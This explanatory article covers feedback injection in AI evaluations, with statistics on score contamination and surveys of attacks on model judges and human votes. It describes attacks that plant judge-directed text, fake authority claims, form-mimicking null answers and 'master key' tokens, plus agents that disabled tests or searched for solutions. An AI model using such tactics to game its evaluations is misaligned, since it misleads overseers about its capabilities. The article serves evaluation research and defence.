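# Feedback injection in AI evaluation: how injected signals distort scores, and how testers detect and limit them

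## What is feedback injection, and where can a signal enter an evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test that turns an AI system's behaviour into a score. The score always depends on some channel of feedback, such as the result of a software test, the verdict of a language model acting as judge, or a person's vote. Feedback injection happens when that channel receives a signal, intentional or not, that does not reflect the quality the evaluator set out to measure. Examples are a sentence planted in an answer to raise the mark a model judge gives, and a bug that gives full marks to an empty file. This is a working definition, because the term has no settled technical meaning and some engineers use almost the same words for something harmless.

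### One evaluation, from task to decision

Suppose an airline wants to know whether a new version of its refund agent is better than the old one. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, which here are a booking database, a web search and a message window. The airline's testers write 200 refund requests, each with its own condition for success. A program called the harness gives the agent one request at a time, lets it work in a copy of the booking system, and saves a transcript of everything the agent read, wrote and did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent evaluation as a test of the model together with the software that runs it.

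The next part is the scorer, which gives each attempt a mark. Anthropic sorts scorers into code, models and people, and the airline uses all three. A script checks the database for the refund. It ignores the agent's closing message that the money is on its way, because the agent can write that without issuing a refund. A model judge marks the agent's messages to the customer against a rubric, the written criteria for a good reply. A panel of volunteers compares replies from the old and new versions side by side and votes for the better one.

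Model judges work in several formats, which Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of attacks on such judges, put into one formula:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

Here X is the set of n answers being judged, C is the context the judge receives with them (instructions, rubric, worked examples), θ is the judge's learned parameters, and R is the verdict. When n = 1, the judging is pointwise, and the judge gives an absolute mark, such as 7 out of 10. When n = 2, it is pairwise, and the judge picks the better answer. When n > 2, it is listwise, and the judge ranks the answers. In pointwise judging, a false signal raises one answer's mark without affecting the others, but in pairwise or listwise judging, moving one answer up also moves at least one other down.

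The airline then combines the marks into one number, a step called aggregation. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the airline gives each request to the agent three times. It can count a request as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, or only if all three do. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts would score about 98% under the first rule and about 42% under the second. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, warns that this choice changes what the evaluation measures. The choice also changes how much one grading mistake matters. Under the first rule, one wrongly accepted attempt is enough to mark a failed request as solved, while under the second, one wrongly rejected attempt is enough to mark a request the agent can handle as failed.

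Finally the airline publishes its result, 81% for the new version against 76% for the old, and switches to the new one. If its engineers then use the marks to adjust the next version, the test becomes an evaluation loop. *REALab* (2020), a study of agents that interfere with their own rewards, distinguishes between reward as evaluation, which indicates how well a system performs its task, and reward as feedback, which trains the system. In an evaluation loop the airline's 81% is used for both, so an error in the score also becomes an error in the next agent.

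### The five entry points

A false signal can get into this pipeline in five places.

1. The text under judgment, X in the formula. Whoever writes an answer also writes part of the judge's input. A reply to a customer might contain a line, addressed to the judge, claiming that a supervisor has already approved the reply. The line has no bearing on how clear the reply is, but it sits in the same stretch of text as the evidence.

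2. The judge's own context, C. This holds the rubric, the worked examples and sometimes stored corrections from earlier cases. An edit here can affect every answer the judge sees, and the author of an answer normally has no access to it, which is why Al Masoud and colleagues separate attacks by authors from attacks on the judge's instructions. Tampering with the data that trained the judge works further upstream, through θ.

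3. Human votes. Employees of the firm that built the new version could join the airline's panel and vote for their own product. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, name human labellers alongside hijacked scoring services as possible sources of corrupted feedback. They add that a bare number is hard to check because it carries so little meaning. A vote is worse still in this respect: it records a preference and no reasons.

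4. Information that reaches the system during its run. The refund agent has a web search, and someone may have posted the expected outcomes online. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found agents that searched the internet for walkthroughs of the security challenges they were supposed to solve. They call this solution contamination. The scorer may work perfectly in such a case. The answer is correct, and the mistake lies in concluding that the agent could have found it alone.

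5. The result the scorer reads. Scorers differ in where they look. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), some benchmarks inspect the state an agent leaves behind, as the airline's script does. MedAgentBench, a test built on medical records, grades a change to a record from the request the agent issued and never reads the record afterwards. Self-report is weaker again, since a well-formed fabrication can pass. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) classified the scorers of nine benchmarks and found only one that relied purely on the form of the output or on the agent's own report. But inspecting the final state is no guarantee either if the agent can alter the thing inspected. Hamin and Edelman found agents that passed software tests by disabling the checks inside them.

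The fifth entry point depends on the trust boundary, the line between what the evaluator controls and what the system or an outsider can change. The airline's script is reliable only to the extent that the airline controls the database and the script itself.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists five sources of trouble, but these are things a benchmark exposes to an agent: published answers, hidden files, predictable task generators, feedback during the run and the scoring software. The list has no obvious place for an outsider who rigs a vote. Its account of how a score becomes misleading is still useful for all five entry points. The benchmark must expose a shortcut, the agent must exploit it, and the score must mislead as a result. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it in its work, Shao and colleagues do not count the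 score as misleading. Where a fair comparison exists, they measure the damage as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score obtained through the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

### Legitimate feedback and injected feedback

Writers use "feedback injection" and similar phrases inconsistently, and the three uses described here are not attacks. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, tells its users to "inject feedback", meaning to add stored corrections to a judge's prompt. Psychscanner's *Feedback Mechanism Tutorial* uses the same verb for adding a short message between trials of an experiment, such as one telling the model whether its last answer was right. In *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), "structured feedback injection" is a training step that puts written criticism of failed maths attempts into a fixed slot in the model's reasoning. A separate checker still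 decides whether the new attempt earns credit.

Security researchers have their own terms. In a study of software that rewrites an AI system's instructions in response to scores, Zhao and colleagues use "feedback manipulation" and "feedback poisoning". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "feedback tampering" for an agent that influences how people train or update its reward function. The field may eventually settle on standard terms. In its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, asked readers which terms should be standardised.

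Legitimate feedback and feedback injection can enter an evaluation in the same way, so the word "inject" doesn't distinguish them. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the signal carries information about the quality the evaluator wants to measure, and whether the rules of the evaluation allow it. Suppose the airline's judge keeps marking down replies that promise a refund in "seven days" because the policy has "one week". An expert adds a correction to the judge's prompt, and the correction applies to both versions of the agent. This correction is relevant to the quality being measured, and the rules allow it. Now suppose somebody adds a note to the same field of the prompt that the new version's replies are usually excellent. This is feedback injection, because the note contains no information about the reply being judged.

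An evaluator can answer the second question only after deciding what the test is for. psychscanner's message about the last answer is appropriate in an experiment on learning, but in a test of unaided recall where questions may repeat, it reveals part of the answer. This is one good reason to define the "measurement construct", the specific ability under test, precisely and in advance, as NAAIMES recommends.

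The two answers can also differ. Shao and colleagues point out that ordinary searching, caching or reading of files can comply with every rule and still spoil the measurement. That counts as feedback injection under the working definition, and the rules need fixing. Conversely, a tester might break protocol by pointing out to the judge genuine mistakes it has missed, but only in the old version's replies. Every tip is true, but the comparison is still wrong because nobody reported the new version's mistakes. The first question therefore has to apply to the score or comparison as a whole, as well as to each message.

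Neither question mentions intent. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's, because an unintended solution leaves the test measuring something other than the intended skill, whatever the model understood. Accidents can do the same damage. If the airline's harness forgets to reset the database between attempts, the refund from the first attempt is still there when the script checks the second, and an agent that did nothing passes. Shao and colleagues document a real case in WildClawBench, a benchmark for agents, where an empty submission received full credit. The gap G was 1.00, the full width of the scale. Intent still matters for deciding whom to blame and whether to expect another attempt to exploit the test.

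### Four neighbouring problems, and a case on the border

Random rating error is the easiest related problem to distinguish from feedback injection. A tired volunteer on the airline's panel sometimes clicks the wrong button, as often for the old version as for the new. These slips add random error without favouring either version, and collecting a hundred times as many independent votes cuts the random error of an average to a tenth. Collecting more votes does not reduce the effect of injected votes if they keep the same share of the total. A narrow margin of error is therefore no evidence that a score is free of injected votes. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show how evaluators can state the uncertainty of a score more precisely, but an uncertainty interval describes variation in the data regardless of who supplied it.

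A judge's built-in bias does push scores in one direction, but nobody has inserted it. Suppose the airline's judge gives longer replies an extra half point, whoever wrote them. Ye and colleagues, whose work Al Masoud and colleagues review, list twelve such tendencies, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a certain position. If a developer learns of the judge's bias and pads every reply with empty sentences, the padding is an injected signal that raises the score by exploiting the bias.

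Training-data contamination happens before the evaluation starts. If the airline's 200 requests and their solutions appeared on a public forum last spring, and the model's developer collected that forum as training text, the agent may answer from memory. Closing off the web during the test will not remove the signal, because it is already in the model's parameters. If the agent instead finds the forum page through its search tool during a task, that is feedback injection by the fourth entry point. (Hamin and Edelman's "solution contamination" refers to this second kind of access, despite the name.) To address training-data contamination, NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private, and a NIST programme covered in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* tests models on data they have not had a chance to see.

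Reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score without doing the task the score should measure, overlaps with feedback injection. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a badly written criterion, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. If the refund agent discovers that the script checks only whether a refund exists, it can game the reward by refunding everybody, including passengers with no claim. The database entries are genuine and the script reports them correctly, so the fault is in the criterion. If the agent instead writes a false "refund issued" line into the log that a scorer reads, it is committing both reward tampering and feedback injection. The supplier's employees on the voting panel commit feedback injection without reward hacking, since the agent did nothing.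 In practice, a bad criterion and a false signal can be hard to distinguish, and Hamin and Edelman's category of "grader gaming" includes cases of both.

Live web search produces the hardest cases. As part of its job, the refund agent looks up the fare rules for a cancelled flight. The search returns a blog post in which a former tester quotes the rules, discusses this very request and gives the correct refund, and the agent issues that amount. Real agents will also come across helpful pages, so the score arguably reflects real use, but real customers' cases do not arrive with a published solution. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) rejects a blanket ban on network access where live lookup belongs to the task. It recommends that benchmarks declare a policy instead, with a list of permitted sites for closed tasks, and dated tasks and logged sources for the open web. If the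 airline had permitted only its own fare pages, the blog post would plainly count as injection. If it declared no policy, the 81% still supports the weaker claim that the agent could resolve these requests with the help of whatever was on the web that day.

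## How much can a few injected signals move a score?

An injected signal usually reaches only some of an evaluation's marks. Statisticians have a standard model for data of this kind, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 in a paper reprinted as *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992). In Huber's contamination model, a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from the distribution P that the analyst wants to study, and the remaining fraction ε comes from some other distribution Q:

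$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

Q can be any distribution. If the clean data have average μ_P and the foreign data have average μ_Q, the mixture has average (1 − ε)μ_P + εμ_Q, so contamination shifts the average by ε(μ_Q − μ_P). With pass/fail marks, scored 1 and 0, both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the shift cannot exceed ε. On a scale from 1 to 10 the limit is 9ε, so contaminating 5% of the marks moves the average by at most 0.45. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ranges for model judges, such as 1–5, 1–10 and 0–100, all of which limit the shift in the same way.

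A limit of ε can still be large compared with the differences that evaluators care about. The airline's two versions, at 76% and 81%, were ten requests apart. In Huber's model, contamination hits requests at random, so many false passes land on requests that had already passed, and raising the score from 76% to 81% takes about 42 false passes. Someone who can see the marks needs only ten, because they can place them all on failures. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) treats this second case as "strong contamination", in which an adversary knows the clean data and the estimator and picks which values to alter.

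An average of unbounded quantities has no such limit. Suppose the airline also reports the mean time per request, and a corrupted log entry gives one request a duration of a billion seconds. The mean over 200 requests becomes about five million seconds. The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives it as 1/(N+1) for the mean of N values, so one bad value is enough, and 1/2 for the median. The median is more robust because it depends on the order of the values and not their size. If 10% of the recorded times are false and enormous, the median moves only to about the 56th percentile of the clean times. For pass/fail marks, though, the median is nearly useless, because it equals 1 whenever more than half the marks are passes, whether the pass rate is 76% or 81%.

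The evaluator also cannot identify the contamination from the marks alone and subtract it. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) notes that no one can recover the true mean without a further assumption about the clean data. A true pass rate of 43% and a true rate of 40% that injection has raised to 43% produce the same list of zeros and ones.

### A judge that makes ordinary mistakes

So far the marks were correct until somebody interfered with them. A model judge also makes mistakes of its own. Let p be the true pass rate, TPR (the true-positive rate) the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Good outputs make up a share p of the total and bad ones 1 − p, so the judge reports

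$$\text{observed} = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

Collecting the terms in p gives observed = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p, and solving for p gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator, called Youden's index, or J, measures how well the judge separates good outputs from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts both kinds equally often. To estimate TPR and FPR, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have marked.

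Suppose 40% of the refund agent's replies are good, and the airline's judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. The raw score is 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.42, and the correction gives (0.42 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.40. The raw score is only slightly off here because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. They would cancel exactly at a true rate of 0.50, while a true rate of 0.70 would give a raw score of 0.66. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that an imperfect judge scores weak systems too high and strong ones too low.

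Now suppose a quarter of the bad replies carry an injected line that raises the judge's chance of accepting them from 0.10 to 0.60. The overall false-positive rate becomes 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.225, and the observed pass rate becomes 0.36 + 0.225 × 0.60 = 0.495. The airline measured its judge on clean replies, so it still uses a false-positive rate of 0.10 and estimates the true pass rate as (0.495 − 0.10)/0.80 ≈ 0.49, when it is still 0.40.

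The calibration removed the judge's ordinary error but enlarged the injected error. Injection added 7.5 points to the raw score, and dividing by J, here 0.80, turned these into 9.4. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so the enlargement is greater. The formula still works with the current FPR of 0.225, giving 0.27/0.675 = 0.40. But the airline can learn that FPR only by having people mark some replies from the affected batch.

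A judge's good validation record does not help with this. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared model judges with human labels on 534 entries and found that the best combinations of model and prompt agreed closely with people. They say they did not investigate the judges' resistance to malicious attacks. Results like theirs supply the 0.10 in the example but are irrelevant to the 0.60.

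As with injected votes, more data doesn't help here, and it can make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose the airline scores 200 replies and calibrates on another 200 clean ones, half good and half bad. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval around the corrected score of about 39% to 59%, which just includes the true 40%. With a hundred times as many replies and labels, and injection at the same rate, the interval narrows to 48.4% to 50.4%, which is far above the true value.

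Injected signals also distort robust estimators such as the median. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the median's squared error under Huber's model is of order 1/n + ε², in units of the data's variance, and no estimator achieves a better rate when ε is below one fifth. More observations reduce only the first term. At 5% contamination (ε = 0.05), the second term is 1/400, so after several hundred observations most of the error comes from contamination.

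### What the recent corrections assume

Papers from 2025 and 2026 on correcting judge scores differ mainly in the source of their human labels, which matters more for injection than the formula does.

Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen estimator and add a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test set and the calibration set. They assume that the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both sets. The sets may have different pass rates, so a team can label one calibration set in advance and reuse it. They also treat human labels as the truth, and they warn that the main assumption may fail if length, style or type of prompt affects the judge differently in the two sets. An attacker can make it fail deliberately by injecting a line. In their test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of anonymous models, the intervals contained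 the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, and the trials split the data at random, so the calibration and test data had the same makeup. An attack that starts after calibration would break that match.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score over all the outputs and subtracts the average difference between judge and human scores on the labelled ones. They prove that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, assuming the labelled outputs are a random draw from the same pool as the rest. Lee and colleagues reply, in effect, that the method becomes biased when the labelled outputs have a different true pass rate from the rest.

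In the airline's case, whether the correction works depends on which batch the labels come from. With labels from the old, clean batch, the judge scores 0.02 higher than the humans, so prediction-powered inference returns 0.495 − 0.02 = 0.475, which is still too high. With labels drawn at random from the affected batch, the expected difference is 0.095 and the method returns 0.40 on average, even if nobody has noticed the attack. Rogan–Gladen would also recover the correct score, given enough labels from that batch. Fresh random labels therefore seem to protect better, provided the injected line does not also sway the human labellers.

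The number of human labels still matters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents the evalstats software package, sets a minimum of 15 human labels for reporting judge statistics. In its simulations, ordinary significance tests on raw judge scores found differences that did not exist, while tests with a prediction-powered correction produced false alarms only at the intended rate. But the injected line appears in 15% of the airline's replies, so a random sample of 15 replies would miss it about 9% of the time.

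Reusing one system's calibration for another is risky even without an attacker. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate, but with shared calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction put it 33 points behind under one judge and 22 points behind under another. Both confidence intervals excluded zero. The raw scores erred in the same direction, but by less. Prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead at around 14 points. Fiedler asks evaluators to report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and to weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models.

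In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found the same problem with successive versions of coding agents. Three judges compared 20 pairs of versions on 250 software issues, with test results as the reference. Correcting the new version's score with error rates measured on the old version raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The judges' median J on these pairs was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction multiplied any change in the judge's errors by roughly three to five, and would multiply an injected shift by the same factor.

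*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated confidence for many groups of answers at once, such as those written by models from the judge's own family. It proves a bound on the bias for groups whose errors the available data representation can capture. This could help if replies with the injected line form such a group and the calibration data include some of them, but clean calibration data would not.

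### Hitting one competitor or all of them

When an evaluation compares systems, how the injected signals are distributed between them can matter more than how many there are. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for two systems, the FPR terms cancel in the difference between their scores, and the judged gap equals the true gap times J (TPR minus FPR). If J is between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks but the systems keep their order.

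Suppose the airline uses the judge from the earlier example to compare two suppliers. Supplier A's agent writes good replies 44% of the time and supplier B's 40%. The attack can affect either a quarter of B's bad replies or an eighth of each supplier's bad replies, which is about the same number in total.

| Injection | Judged score of A | Judged score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 42.0% | A leads by 3.2 points |
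| Spread over both | 48.7% | 45.75% | A leads by 2.95 points |
| All on B | 45.2% | 49.5% | B leads by 4.3 points |

Spreading the attack evenly across both systems inflates both scores by more than three points but hardly affects the choice between them, while concentrating it on B reverses the choice. Li's condition for a reversal is that the part of the error specific to one system exceeds J times the true gap, so closely matched systems are the easiest to reorder. When the attack is concentrated on B, that part of the error is 7.5 points, which exceeds the threshold of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 points.

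A judge can reverse a ranking without any attack if its errors affect one model more than another. In Li's data on customer-service agents for a simulated shop, a check of the final database put GPT-4o 9 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the judge GPT-6 Sol put it almost 18 points ahead. Claude habitually called a tool and answered the customer in the same turn, which the shop's written policy forbade and the database check ignored. The judge often cited this rule when it rejected Claude's successful conversations. A reversed ranking by itself is therefore weak evidence of injection.

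Chosen changes to human votes also move a ranking more than random ones do. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They extended the method of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), which estimates how much each vote affects the ranking, removes the most influential votes and recalculates. Reversing three well-chosen votes, or deleting five, changed the top model. Thirty random changes barely disturbed the overall order, and even thirty chosen reversals left most of it intact, with a rank correlation of about 0.985 with the original, where 1 means identical.

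Three votes can decide first place only if the leaders are almost level. Changing the top model in MT-Bench took 46 reversed votes, even though it is a smaller dataset, with 3,355 human comparisons. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, under which two neighbouring models count as having swapped places only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. Meeting it took 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena data, swapping the 22nd and 23rd places took twelve reversed votes instead of one.

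## How can an answer's text sway a model judge?

The airline example assumed that an injected line raises a judge's chance of accepting a bad reply from 10% to 60%. In experiments on real judges, the effect ranges from none to near-certain acceptance, depending on the judge, the scoring format and the kind of text.

An answer's text can sway a model judge because the judge receives its instructions and the answer as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. It computes its verdict from the whole sequence. Headings and quotation marks can show where an answer begins and ends, but they are also text, so whoever writes the answer can add more of them. According to *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in long documents, language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from other material in the same prompt.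 Security researchers call planting instructions in such material prompt injection.

A judge that ignored every planted instruction could still be swayed. Its verdict has to depend on the answer, so anything in the answer that it associates with quality can raise the mark. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore separates instructive attacks, which give the judge a direct command, from content attacks, which shift the verdict by changing the material being judged.

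### Text that addresses the judge

In 2024, Shi and colleagues published JudgeDeceiver, an early attack on judges that pick the best of several answers. Its program searches for a sequence of tokens that, once added to the attacker's answer, makes the judge pick that answer.

JudgeDeceiver is one of 45 works that Al Masoud and colleagues selected from 863 for their survey of judge security. They sort the works by whether the judge is attacked, used to attack, used to defend, or used as a measuring tool in security research. They included a preprint only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, so they probably missed recent work by newcomers.

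Also in 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a judge could prefer an answer with no content. They built "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question, and entered them in three automatic benchmarks with GPT-4-1106-preview as the judge. In one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each entrant's replies to 805 instructions with a reference model's. Fixed texts containing self-praise, or simply an instruction to choose them, won less than 1% of the comparisons.

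A text that imitated the layout of the judge's form did far better. The judge treated the imitation as the real task, which left it comparing two blank answers, and it chose between them by position. This null model had a win rate of 76.8%, after the benchmark's usual correction for judges' preference for long answers. When Zheng and colleagues added a prefix found by automated search, the rate rose to 86.5%. The best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The search used public instructions from elsewhere, so keeping the benchmarks' questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

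Some judges were harder to mislead than others. Without the prefix, the imitation won only 2.9% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, possibly because these models follow instructions less well than GPT-4. A search aimed at each judge then raised both figures to about 95%. The failure of a ready-made attack is therefore weak evidence that a judge would withstand an attacker who can query it repeatedly.

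*LongPIBench* extends the measurements of planted instructions to 2026, though mostly for small models. Liu and colleagues tested paper reviewing, CV screening, code review and email summaries, using 100 synthetic documents for each task plus sets of real ones. In paper reviewing, an attack succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9, with 9 the highest rating. Five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave such ratings to 2–4% of clean papers and to 92–100% of papers containing a message that claimed to come from the conference organisers.

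In some tasks, pretending to have authority worked better than giving commands. In code review, a message posing as a senior engineer's succeeded in 87–91% of attempts, while a combination of older command-based tricks succeeded in 33–55% on the same five models. The planted text worked at the beginning, middle or end of a document. These rates are weak evidence about larger judges, but a team that runs a small open model to save money should take them seriously.

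### Near-empty answers that judges accept

Some short texts raise a score without telling the judge to do anything. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched for "universal" phrases, a few words that raise the mark of whatever text they follow. They built each phrase one word at a time, adding the word that most raised the average mark from FlanT5-xl, a small open model. The search needed only 40 summaries from one dataset and 24 chat replies from another. Adding four words raised FlanT5-xl's average mark for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 on the summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 on the chat replies.

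Pairwise judging resisted the attack much better. A text's average chance of beating a rival was 50% before the attack and between 51% and 57% after it. Raina and colleagues suggest that a universal phrase is harder to find for pairwise judging because it has to work against every possible rival text, so they recommend pairwise judging as a defence. But JudgeDeceiver and the null models both defeated pairwise judges with text built for that format, so the advantage probably holds only against attacks designed for absolute marks.

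The phrases also affected judges that were not used in the search. They raised the continuity scores that Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 gave chat replies, but had mixed effects on scores for summaries.

Some judges can be swayed by phrases that weren't specially chosen. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers discovered this when a training run failed. The model was trained with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each answer with a reference solution and replied yes or no. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only stock openers, which announce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept accepting them. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output has moved from a reference version of the model, surged at the same time.

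Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such inputs, which they call "master keys", on 12 judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were three English openers and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from two general reasoning sets and three mathematics sets. None of the inputs answers any question, so every acceptance is a false positive.

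| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one input on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
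| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Other teams trained Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM specifically to check answers against references. The two Master-RMs are the study's own retrained judges.

The rates behind the averages vary widely between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the inputs on one set of general questions but 28.2% on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. GPT-4o did worse on easier mathematics, accepting 21.5% on primary-school arithmetic and 3.6% on the AIME. An evaluator who checks a judge on one kind of question can't assume the result holds for another.

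Larger judges aren't necessarily harder to sway, either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate but agreed poorly with other judges on ordinary answers. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters agreed well and had fairly low false-positive rates, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

The 72-billion-parameter model accepted two thirds of the master keys, even though it agreed closely with human markers on 500 ordinary answers. Its Cohen's kappa on those answers was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but an evaluator can easily check by submitting a few blank answers.

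### Invented authority and polished phrasing

An answer can also show outward signs of quality that have no bearing on whether it is right. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three such signs on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. For each sign, they made 500 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and asked each model to choose between them. In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented studies and institutions, while the right one was plain. In the confidence test, the wrong answer was assertive and the right one hesitant. In the formatting test, the wrong answer had equations and step headings, while the right one was plain text.

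| Judge | Right choices, invented authority | Right choices, confident phrasing | Right choices, formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

The main results don't include the judges' accuracy on the same pairs without the added signs, so some errors may have causes other than the citations. However, the authority and confidence tests both drew their questions from TruthfulQA, and Opus made almost no mistakes in the confidence test. Difficult questions probably don't explain why it chose the wrong answer in a fifth of the authority pairs. With the invented citations, Gemma did no better than chance.

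Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They added 11 kinds of biasing feature to answers to 50 questions. Six judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly gave the altered answers lower marks than the clean ones. An incorrect or irrelevant reference cut GPT-4o's average mark from 9.12 to 3.94 out of 10, while padding cut it only to 8.78.

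The difference in design explains much of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues chose the 50 questions whose clean answers had the highest marks, so the altered versions had almost no room to rise. They also added references that made good answers worse, whereas Yin and colleagues added citations that supported bad answers. Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge had given it roughly 9 or more, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.94 that a GPT-4o judge gave afterwards. Their results show that a judge can penalise an irrelevant reference when it marks one answer at a time, but they are weak evidence that a false reference can't raise a wrong answer's mark.

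### Peer review

People have made real attempts to sway model judges in scientific peer review. Submissions to the large AI conferences have outgrown the supply of reviewers, and many reviewers now use language models. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 21% of the reviews outright for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and that people wrote only 43% without any AI help. These figures are rough because detectors of AI text make mistakes.

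In July 2025 the journal *Nature* reported that scientists were hiding messages to AI reviewers in their papers. Some used white or very small type, which a person would overlook but a model reading the file's text would receive like any other sentence. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the subject, cites controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised the ratings in AI reviews and reduced the number of weaknesses they listed. Some models in those studies remained highly vulnerable, while others resisted much better.

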